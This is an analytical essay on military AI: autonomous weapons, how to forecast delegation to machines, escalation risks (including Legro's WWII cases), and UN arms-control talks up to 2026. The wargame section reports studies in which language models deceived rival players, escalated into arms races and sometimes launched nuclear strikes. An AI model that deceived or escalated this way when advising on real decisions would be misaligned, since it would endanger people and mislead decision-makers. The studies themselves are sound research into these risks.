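Depending on the measure, Russia either far exceeded the goal or fell far short of it. In September 2025 its defense minister, Andrei Belousov, said that unmanned systems carried out up to 80 percent of fire missions in the war zone, according to China Daily (2025). But ground robots carry only about 0.2 percent of the Russian military's supplies by volume, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. The number of designs is no better as a measure, because it doesn't show how much the robots are used. StateWatch's *Russian Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs) in the War Against Ukraine* identified 32 Russian models and found at least 20 types in combat,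 despite the small share of supplies they carry.

Even with a complete inventory, the unmanned share of an army's equipment depends on whether it is measured by number or by value. For example, if an army has 10,000 crewed vehicles worth $2 million each and 100,000 drones worth $1,000 each, its equipment is 91 percent unmanned by number but 0.5 percent by value.

The goal also did not measure delegation, since a drone flown by a remote pilot is unmanned too. Russian authors whom Thomas cites wrote in 2019 that the military still trusted only humans with the decision to open fire. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russia applies AI selectively and treats its use in higher-level decisions as secondary and experimental. Even if Russia had reached the 30 percent goal, that would have revealed very little about how many decisions it delegated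 to machines.

The program was probably right about the growing importance of unmanned weapons but wrong about ground robots. Much of its success came late. Russia's first armed drone entered service only in late 2020, according to *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* (Marcinek and Han, 2023). A forecaster checking progress that year would reasonably have expected the goal to fail on nearly every measure. The invasion of Ukraine then advanced Russia's drones more than the program's first six years had.

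### Signs to watch, ranked by how hard they are to fake

Russia's robots were partly meant to impress. The Foreign Policy Research Institute links them to the country's wish for recognition as a great power. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to signs that would be costly to fake. This list starts with the hardest:

| Sign that Marland lets weapons choose crewed targets | Difficulty of faking it | Other possible explanation |
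|---|---|---|
| 1. Captured weapons have no parts for an operator's link | Marland would have to send many working weapons into combat without pilots | Someone chose the target before launch |
| 2. Drones repeatedly hit moving vehicles where no radio link could work | Witnesses and wreckage are on both sides of the front | A fiber-optic cable carried the pilot's commands |
| 3. An inquiry or trial examines an attack that software chose | The admission is embarrassing and may end careers | Officers are blaming the software for their own mistake |
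| 4. New units, training courses and promotions appear | They take years and cost money | The units fly their drones by hand |
| 5. The army buys suitable processors and cameras | Purchases leave trade records, though front companies can hide the buyer | The parts only help with navigation |
| 6. Weapons attack on their own in exercises | The organizers choose the targets and what observers see | Commanders would never allow it in combat |
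| 7. Officials announce autonomous weapons | It costs almost nothing | The weapons are late, or do less than officials claim |

Signs that are hard to fake can still be ambiguous. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* forecasts that Russia's reforms will create about 190 unmanned-systems battalions, most of them for drones. That many battalions would be hard to fake, but they could all use drones that need a pilot's approval for each attack.

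Systems often look more autonomous in demonstrations than they are. According to The Washington Times, the Russian control system Unicum, which can run a group of ten robots, drew comparisons with the film *The Terminator*, but it prompted human operators for approval to destroy targets.

Official announcements deserve the least weight, even when they are specific. In December 2025 Belousov said that deliveries of drones with automatic target acquisition had begun that year, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). Even if true, this doesn't establish whether a person approves the target. Belousov had also promised to complete Russia's new drone branch by the third quarter of 2025. The deadline slipped to November and then to 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia reveals war costs hit 80% of defense budget in rare admission*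 (2025).

A military can also pretend that its drones are less autonomous than they are. If Marland feared criticism, it could fit each drone with a radio that nobody used and claim that an operator was always in control. Radio intercepts or the drone's own logs would be better evidence of human control than an antenna.

The forecaster should decide in advance roughly how much each sign will move the forecast. If Marland's enemy displayed captured drones with no control link, that might multiply the odds by four and raise the forecast from 47 percent to 78 percent. An announcement might multiply the odds by only 1.1, raising the forecast to 50 percent. If a drone killed Marland's own troops, and headquarters then required a pilot's approval for every attack, much as American commanders restricted the Army's Patriot crews in 2003, the forecaster might halve the odds, lowering the forecast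 to 31 percent.

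## Effects on escalation between states

The Marland forecast covers only what one country's weapons do, but whether a war grows also depends on how the enemy responds. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. People feared accidental escalation long before AI. As CNAS (2024) recounts, political scientists have argued for decades about whether mobilization plans made European states "sleepwalk" into the First World War, and Cold War leaders worried about false alarms, faulty weapons and officers acting without permission.

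### How delegation could lead to escalation

Delegating decisions to machines can leave people less time to correct an error. If a ship's crew needs six minutes to work out that an approaching aircraft is an airliner, they can stop a system that waits eight minutes before firing, but not one that fires after two. Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Any military that faces fast missiles has this shortage of time, though culture can affect how crews use automatic mode.

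Faster targeting also allows more attacks per day, and so more chances for a serious mistake. Suppose one strike in 1,000 hits something that another country would treat as a major provocation, such as its embassy. A military that makes 20 strikes a day would hit such a target about once every 50 days, while an equally accurate one that makes 1,000 would do so about once a day. This too could happen to any military, although commanders choose how much of a long target list to attack.

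The other side may also think a machine's mistake was deliberate. If a drone crosses a border because of a software fault, the country it hits can see the attack but not the fault. An apology may not help, because a government that had ordered the attack could blame the software too. Military culture probably matters most here, because officers have to guess what the enemy intended and their habits can influence the guess.

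Finally, software may misread the enemy's signals. States at war communicate partly through actions such as pulling ships back or sparing a capital city. A diplomat might recognize a withdrawal as an offer to stop fighting, while software trained to predict attacks might label it as regrouping for the next one. Any military's software could make this mistake, because there have been few crises between nuclear powers to train it on. Culture affects whether anyone with political knowledge checks the software's interpretation before the military acts on it.

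Some Chinese officers have proposed a division of labor that might help. Iida describes a 2019 article by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, who wanted machines to command air, missile and network defenses because people react too slowly. Humans would take direct command in politically sensitive cases and would always decide when to start and stop fighting. But for humans to take over, someone has to recognize a sensitive case in time, and the crew of the USS Vincennes learned that their target was an airliner only after they had shot it down.

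### Submarines, bombers and gas in the Second World War

The most detailed evidence that military culture affects escalation comes from World War II, long before militaries used AI. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares how Britain and Germany handled three kinds of warfare that governments had condemned between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Both countries wanted to avoid all three when the war began. Accidents happened in each, but only some led to escalation.

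Legro argues that organizational culture explains why militaries respond differently to an enemy's accidents. If a kind of warfare suits a military's usual way of fighting, its officers prepare for it, tend to treat an enemy's accident as deliberate, and press for a response. If it doesn't, they tend to accept that the accident was unintended, and may even hide it.

International rules forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people aboard. Hitler ordered his navy to obey these rules because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. But on September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine under Joseph Lemp torpedoed the British liner Athenia, killing 112 people. Lemp's commander had repeated the order that day and the evening was clear, but Lemp said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser.

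Legro blames the submarine force's culture. The force had trained its captains to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity, and did not explain how to follow the rules until the eve of war. By October, Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

The Royal Navy prized battleships and didn't train its submarines to attack trade. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away. The Salmon surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft chased the submarine off. The Bremen was carrying troops, so the Salmon could legally have sunk it without warning.

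With bombing, the two countries' roles were reversed. British aircraft bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly without authorization, and Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had lost his head. The Luftwaffe existed mainly to support the army and had little interest in bombing cities for its own sake. On August 24, twelve German bombers overshot their targets east of London and hit the city. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The RAF had believed since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's will to fight.

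The British and German armies both disliked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it. German officers wanted to move fast, and gas clogged supply lines and needed central control, which conflicted with mission command. Both militaries therefore played down incidents that could have started a gas war. When Polish troops used mustard gas against German soldiers in 1939, the German military assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it, and a general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombs hit an American ship that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas killed many people, and the Allies covered it up.

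During the fighting at Anzio, in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and the gas drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. If a machine had retaliated within seconds, the message would have arrived too late to prevent it.

Legro compared his theory with three others. "Friction" is the confusion of war, which makes accidents hard to predict. In a "security dilemma", each side escalates because it fears the other will strike first. Traditional organization theory expects militaries to use whatever they have planned and trained for. The table shows whether each theory predicted an accident or escalation:

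| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organization theory | Culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks another British submarine | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine meets the Bremen | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German submarine meets the Athenia | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
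| Britain, gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany, gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Organizational culture fits all seven cases, and traditional organization theory fits three. The other two explanations each made a clear prediction in six cases and fit two of them.

### Objections to Legro

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Legro knew the outcomes when he chose the cases and worked out what each theory predicted. The cases also come from only two countries in one war. The first broke no taboo, because the submarine sank a friendly warship by mistake. The Bremen encounter came three months after the sinking of the Athenia, when every captain knew how serious the consequences of sinking a liner could be.

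Military circumstances explain much of the bombing. In May 1940 the Luftwaffe was busy helping to defeat France, and Hitler hoped for peace with Britain. In August, Britain had few other ways to attack Germany. Churchill had already shown interest in July in bombing Berlin, so the raid on London may have been only an excuse to do it. Some historians think he wanted to draw German bombers away from the RAF's airfields, though Legro finds little direct evidence for this. Legro replies that Germany still held back after France fell and it was clear that Britain would fight on. He also argues that RAF culture helps explain why bombers were the weapon Churchill had available. But historians disagree about the Luftwaffe's culture, and Williamson Murray argues that it did take strategic bombing seriously.

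Fear of retaliation could explain the restraint over gas. In 1942 the British army wanted to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, because a response might have led to gas attacks on India. Legro's best answer to this explanation is that British chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. But Germany could still have used gas in Europe at that point.

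Other scholars disagree about how much culture can explain. In *Culture Clash*, Desch argued that cultural theories can at best usefully supplement "realist" ones, which explain what states do mainly by power and threats. In a reply in *Isms and Schisms* (Duffield, Farrell and colleagues, 1999), John Duffield accused Desch of setting a harder test for culture than for realism. He also pointed out that Desch had accepted that culture might explain more when circumstances don't dictate a clear response. An accidental attack is often such a case, because a government can plausibly either retaliate or accept an apology. Legro's theory is therefore more useful for predicting how a state will interpret an accident than whether it will go to war.

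To forecast how AI might affect escalation, it helps to know which service would advise the government after an accident, and whether the weapon involved suits the way that service prefers to fight. A navy that has built its plans around drone swarms might use a stray enemy drone as a reason to launch its own, while one whose admirals dislike drones might prefer to call the incident a malfunction. A service's preferred way of fighting is separate from its trust in subordinates. Lemp's force, for example, encouraged its captains to take the initiative, but had taught them to use it to attack.

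Training could change these habits. CNAS (2022) suggests exercises in which officers playing the enemy treat an American unit's actions as hostile and escalate, so that the unit's commanders can practice calming the situation. It describes the US Air Force as already alert to accidental escalation in air combat and suggests that other services could learn from it.

### A chain of three replies

An accident rarely starts a large war unless both sides keep responding. Suppose a weapon from state B hits state A by mistake. A strikes back, B replies, and A strikes again. If each side replies without human review 80 percent of the time, the probability that all three replies happen without review is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If B replies without review only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.13.

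One cautious side can therefore prevent three-quarters of these chains even if the other changes nothing. The effect is larger in longer chains. With five replies, B's caution lowers the probability from 0.33 to 0.02. In the chain of three, the probability would be even lower, at 0.03, if A were the cautious side instead of B, because A makes two of the replies.

Officers who review a reply can stop it, but they may choose not to. If B's officers review 80 percent of the replies and order half of those, B replies 60 percent of the time overall. The probability of three replies is then at least 0.38, and some of the escalation is deliberate.

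Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that each reply is independent of what came before, which is unlikely in a real crisis. A's first strike might kill B's soldiers, leading B to switch its weapons to automatic mode. If this raised B's rate of unreviewed replies from 20 to 70 percent, the probability of the full chain would rise from 0.13 to 0.45.

The same conditions can also affect both sides. Suppose each state replies without review 60 percent of the time in half of all crises, and every time in the other half because missiles are already in the air. The average is still 80 percent, but the probability of three unreviewed replies rises from 0.51 to 0.61. Dependence between the replies can also lower this probability, for instance if the first exchange frightens both governments into taking back control.

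A state that requires human approval before its AI weapons fire may not stay cautious in a crisis. If a rival knows that these weapons wait for approval, it may be tempted to destroy them first, and the state's officers will then have a reason to stop waiting. Forecasters should therefore estimate how often officers will review the AI's decisions during a crisis, when review is likely to be less frequent than in peacetime.

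### Wargames with people and with language models

In 2020 the RAND Corporation published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, about a wargame set in a future crisis in East Asia. The players commanded forces that made wide use of AI and autonomous weapons, and the speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A single wargame can show how such escalation could happen, but not how often it would.

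Language models made it possible to run many war games cheaply. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same model play all eight fictional countries in each game, which lasted 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started the games from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

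Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this escalation. They repeated the neutral version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran it ten times for each change they tested. Some changes lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Others added fewer than 50 words to its roughly 1,800-word instructions.

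| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries took about six nuclear actions in total over the ten games without any change, and none with the request to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

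The study shows that a model's aggression depends heavily on its settings and instructions, but not that the changes improved its advice. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have received an excellent score. The conflict grew over the 14 days even with the most effective changes. If a few words can make a model more cautious, a similarly small change could probably also make it more aggressive.

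*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action didn't have to match, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time.

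The models often deceived each other. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. No model withdrew or gave in, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines greatly changed the models' behavior. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 won none of its four games against other models without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and only two of six with one. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a model that seems passive in testing could behave very differently when it is about to lose.

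Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. The opposing model had to infer whether the attack was deliberate, as Britain and Germany did in Legro's cases. A useful next study would run the same accidents with human officers from different services to see which ones retaliate.

Comparisons with people matter because human players escalate too. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. More recent tests, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), cover proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. A military could run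 such a test on each new model before using it, since results for one model may not apply to another.

### How militaries would use the models

In most of these simulations, the model's choice was final. Real militaries are much more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it decide, as Rivera and colleagues expected. Some already use language models to rank targets, but there is no public evidence that any has let one decide whether to start a war or use nuclear weapons. A model that launches a nuclear attack in a simulation may therefore have no influence on a real crisis if a president ignores its advice.

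A model's advice can shape a decision even when a person makes it. If a general asks for three options and the model offers a blockade, an air strike and a larger air strike, the general may choose the blockade and consider it restrained. An experienced diplomat might have suggested a private message to the other side. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on a model's advice would in effect let it make the decisions.

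A military's culture can affect an AI model's advice before anyone reads it, because officers write the model's instructions. A staff that values taking the initiative might tell the model to look for opportunities to attack, while a more cautious staff might ask it to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that this difference in instructions could make a large difference to the advice, even if both staffs used the same model in the same crisis.

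Researchers could test whether organizational culture affects escalation by asking officers from several services to write instructions for one model, then running the same wargame with each set. If the results varied more between services than between models, culture would deserve more weight in forecasts of escalation.

### Could AI make escalation less likely?

Better information should prevent some accidents. The Vincennes crew might have held fire if their screens had clearly shown that the aircraft was climbing. Software could also give leaders more evidence that an alarm is false. This argument is sound for errors about what is happening but weaker for errors about what the enemy intends, which a sharper satellite image may not reveal.

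AI software that gives a state better information could calm that state but also frighten its enemy. Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian writers worry that AI could make it possible to destroy a country's leaders or its nuclear forces in a first strike. A state that feared losing its missiles this way might put them on higher alert or launch them sooner.

Using machines instead of soldiers may reduce the pressure for revenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling off the strike would probably have been much harder if a pilot had died.

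But governments may also take more risks with machines. A retired Chinese major general has argued that robots would spare soldiers' lives but make war easier, as Huang reports in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*. Drones could make each clash less likely to escalate while making clashes more common. Suppose two countries have ten clashes in a decade, each with a 10 percent chance of growing into a war. On average, they should expect one war. If drones halved that chance but tripled the number of clashes, the expected number of wars would rise to 1.5.

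According to Puranen and Kukkola, Pang Hongliang of China's National Defense University argued in a 2018 book that autonomous weapons would lower the political and economic costs of war, so advanced powers would use force more often against weaker countries. Pang also argued that limited wars might break out even between great powers, because escalation would be easier to control when most of the fighters were robots. Pang imagined the robots fighting at sea or in deserts, far from cities.

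Such a war would stay limited only if the losing side accepted defeat once its robots were gone. That side might instead send soldiers, or attack the staffed factories and command centers behind the enemy's robots. No model accepted defeat in Payne's games, though the games are a poor guide to human leaders.

For Pang's argument to hold, the fighting would also have to take place away from people. Ukraine has had some of the heaviest drone fighting in history, much of it in and around towns. China's current military strategy focuses on Taiwan and the South China Sea. The argument might hold for a clash between drones over open water, but an invasion of Taiwan would put some 23 million people in the middle of the war.

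## Effects on arms control

A cautious state can stop many cycles of retaliation on its own, but it takes a risk if its rival is less cautious. An agreement could let both states accept the same limit on delegating decisions to AI at once. How much it would help depends on which limits each military would accept and whether others could verify that it was complying.

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

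### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | Militaries likely to resist | What compliance looks like | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a type of weapon | Services that have built their plans around it, and armies short of soldiers | Nobody builds, stores or uses it | Build it with an approval step, then remove the step with a software update |
| Require human approval | Forces that face missile salvos or heavy jamming | A person examines each target before the attack | Approve every target at a glance |
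| Limit where or when a system may act | Services that prefer to attack deep in enemy territory | Attacks occur only in the agreed area and period | Claim that a pilot flew the drone that struck outside it |
| Share information to prevent accidents | Secretive militaries, and leaders who don't want their officers talking to a rival | Each side announces exercises and answers calls | Ignore a call, or describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction |

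The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, want to ban weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons that deliberately target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Few officers want an unpredictable weapon, but militaries could disagree about how much uncertainty is too much. The ban on targeting people seems clearer but could also be disputed, because a drone that targets trucks will also kill their drivers.

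States agree to ban a weapon most easily when their officers have little use for it. CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, before any army depended on them. Both armies in Ukraine already rely on drones with onboard guidance, so a ban on more autonomous weapons would meet more resistance. A state may also abandon a ban when it feels threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because the danger from Russia had grown since they joined, though their military cultures had hardly changed.

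The *Rolling text* of December 2025, a draft from the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), proposed limits on the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself, and on their area, duration and types of target.

A limit on where armed drones may fly is much easier to check if it covers all of them, whether a person or software chooses the target. If two rivals agreed to keep all armed drones 20 kilometers from their border, radar or wreckage could show that a drone had crossed the line. If the rule applied only to drones that choose their own targets, observers would also need to know what software the drone was running. Limits on location would suit a tense border better than a war in which the front keeps moving.

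### Why human control is hard to verify

Almost every military already says that people control its weapons, so a rule requiring human approval would be easy to accept. It would also be hard to verify, because militaries can operate the same system with careful human review or with none.

Two targeting cells could use identical software, with one checking every target properly and the other approving each within ten seconds. An inspector who visited both would find the same computers, the same number of desks and a log showing that a person approved every strike. A single cell could also check carefully on a quiet morning and hardly at all during an attack that night.

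The expert group tried to define autonomous weapons without relying on what a crew does. On the last day of talks, its chair said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under that definition, a missile battery with a fully automatic mode could count as autonomous even while its crew approved each launch. Inspectors can check what a system can do more easily than how its crew usually operates it. But the definition would cover weapons that many states already own, and applying it would not establish which mode a crew had used in a particular attack.

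The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. The definition covers sending a drone to find "tanks" but apparently not sending it against a tank column that an officer has identified, although the wreckage could look the same after either attack.

### What evidence would cost in secrecy

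States could offer several kinds of evidence that people really review targets:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Time spent on each target, images opened, targets rejected | Whether the reviewer was paying attention | Sensors, informants and the reviewers' maximum pace |
| Staffing | Whether enough people were on duty to check the targets | What those people did | The size of targeting units |
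| Training | Whether reviewers learn to question the software | Whether commanders give them time to do so | Tactics and known software faults |
| Purchase contracts | Which human checks the military asked for | Whether units bypass them | Planned capabilities and suppliers |
| Observed tests | Whether a crew can catch planted errors | How the crew behaves unobserved | How the system responds to an attack |

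Procurement contracts may deserve more attention in arms control than they get. According to a UNODA notice for an event by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, when militaries buy a system, they carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines should interact. A contract might, for example, require an officer to open a recent image before the approval button works. China's military has taken its AI purchase requests offline, so it would probably resist showing contracts to foreigners.

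Logs are the most direct evidence. Suppose a military made 1,000 strikes and nobody properly checked 10 percent of the targets. If inspectors picked 30 records at random, they would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of these strikes. If the share were 1 percent, the chance would be only 26 percent. Inspectors would also have to recognize a bad review from its record, and an officer who leaves an image open for ten minutes while doing something else creates a record that looks like a careful review.

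Disclosing strike logs would give rivals valuable information. A rival who learned that five reviewers took 40 seconds per target could work out that more than seven or eight targets a minute would overwhelm them. A state could reduce this risk by keeping the logs secret but publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the log. Years later, it could show a few logs to a neutral investigator, who would compare them with the codes. This would expose any changes to those logs, but not strikes that nobody recorded.

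Inspectors could test how carefully a crew reviews targets by planting errors. If they planted 20, a good crew might catch 16 and a careless crew only 2. But almost any crew will be careful in front of an inspector, so a high score shows that the crew can review targets properly, not that it usually does.

But a test can be useful when combined with cruder facts. Suppose the crew needed ten minutes per target to score well, and the military later announced 600 strikes a day. At that pace, four reviewers on eight-hour shifts could check only 192 targets a day. Even without seeing the logs, the inspectors would have good reason to doubt the military's claim of careful review, unless the military had checked many of the targets in advance.

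None of this evidence would be conclusive, and some states have already ruled out parts of it. Turkey told the expert group that the group's report must not require anyone to share source code or training data.

### The UN talks in 2026

The expert group adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after three years of work. The report contains a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and says that complying with it requires "control and human judgment".

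Brazil, Norway and Ireland complained that the report no longer called for weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for their use to be traceable, according to the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Traceability matters for verification because an investigator can't check a decision that left no record. Brazil said all earlier drafts had included these requirements. The December 2025 draft did not use those words, though it called for people to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

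*US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of safeguards at UN talks on AI weapons, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. According to 谭's article for China's state news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), the Post also reported that each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers to a closed session on the last day, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with their changes. Austria's delegate publicly supported part of this account, complaining of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, but did not name those delegations.

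The next decision was due at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, from November 16 to 20. In October, Peru's ambassador proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft a year sooner.

The proposal became weaker overnight as the conference ran into Saturday morning. By about 2 a.m., "protocol" had become "instrument", which need not be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m., according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist,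 2026) reports that members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the softer agreement. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) attributes it to Russia's opposition, while Jurist and Løvold also blame the United States. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that criticizes opponents of a treaty, so its judgments are not neutral, but it records the changes in wording in unusual detail. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it.

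Either country can still veto a binding rule in 2028. A forecast about autonomous weapons up to 2030, like the one for Marland, should therefore give little weight to the chance of a CCW ban.

### Who backed and who refused

The record outside the CCW is just as mixed. The UN vote counts here come from Løvold and the ICRC, and the count of states open to a binding instrument comes from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, as quoted by Jurist.

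| Step | Who backed it | Who refused |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly committee vote, 2023 | 164 states, including the United States | Five voted against, including Russia and India |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The United States and more than 50 others | China, Russia and India did not endorse it |
| Statement on human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | The United States and China | No other state took part |
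| Summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine | The United States and China did not sign |
| UN General Assembly committee vote, October 2026 | 163 states | The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained |
| Binding CCW instrument, November 2026 | 98 states supported negotiations or were open to them | The United States and Russia blocked a mandate |

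The two UN votes are not directly comparable because the 2023 resolution mainly stressed the urgency of the problem and asked for a report, while the 2026 one called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations". A government could support the first and oppose the second without contradicting itself.

The Political Declaration asks states to use military AI lawfully, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It is not binding, has no inspections and does not require a person to approve each attack. An early version called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final text omitted this.

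In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably an easy promise to make, since neither leader wanted to give that decision to a machine. The statement did not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system. The statement is still useful as a public standard, because a later government would have to explain why it was abandoning the commitment.

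### What states mean by human control

In September 2025, CCW delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The choice of terms affects what is allowed. For example, suppose an officer sends a drone to search an area of open country for tanks for one hour. The drone selects a tank and attacks it without the officer's approval, though the officer could have called it back.

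| State or organization | Its terms | Would this attack meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment, under Directive 3000.09 | Probably, if senior officials had approved the weapon |
| Russia | Human control, in forms that each state chooses | Yes, if Russia considered the officer's role sufficient |
| China | In a 2022 paper for the talks, a ban on weapons that are fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves | Yes, because the officer could stop it |
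| Turkey | No duty of constant, direct human control | Yes |
| Germany | No weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Probably, because an officer set its limits |
| ICRC | "Meaningful human control", with bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons | Possibly, with strict limits on area and time |

Governments that disagree about a treaty might all permit the same attack. They differ more on who should decide whether control was adequate. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves, and the United States favored voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. The ICRC wants binding rules for everyone.

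The Chinese definition is especially narrow, because a weapon must have all the listed features for China to consider it unacceptable. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. China can therefore support a ban in principle while developing most of the autonomous weapons that others worry about. This is consistent with its military newspaper's statements that commanders must have final authority.

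### Does culture block agreement?

One view is that militaries will not accept a common rule because they differ too much in how they trust people and machines. Some events in Geneva seem to support this view. India's delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities", and Turkey refused to accept human control as a new legal standard.

The main opponents of negotiations do not share a military culture. Lex International named the United States, Russia, Israel and India as key opponents, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), yet American, Russian and Israeli forces have very different traditions of command. These countries all have serious enemies and can build or buy advanced weapons. The seven countries that pressed for an early treaty include Ireland, New Zealand and Panama, which would give up much less because Ireland and New Zealand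 have small forces and Panama has no army.

Governments have also changed their positions faster than military cultures usually change. The United States supported a non-binding call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023 and a similar document in 2024, but refused to sign the one in 2026. China backed only the first of the three. A change of president probably explains more of the American shift than any change among military officers.

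Public opinion does not explain the split between governments either. Løvold cites Ipsos polling that found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries. If people in many countries hold similar views but their governments vote differently, national culture is unlikely to be the main cause.

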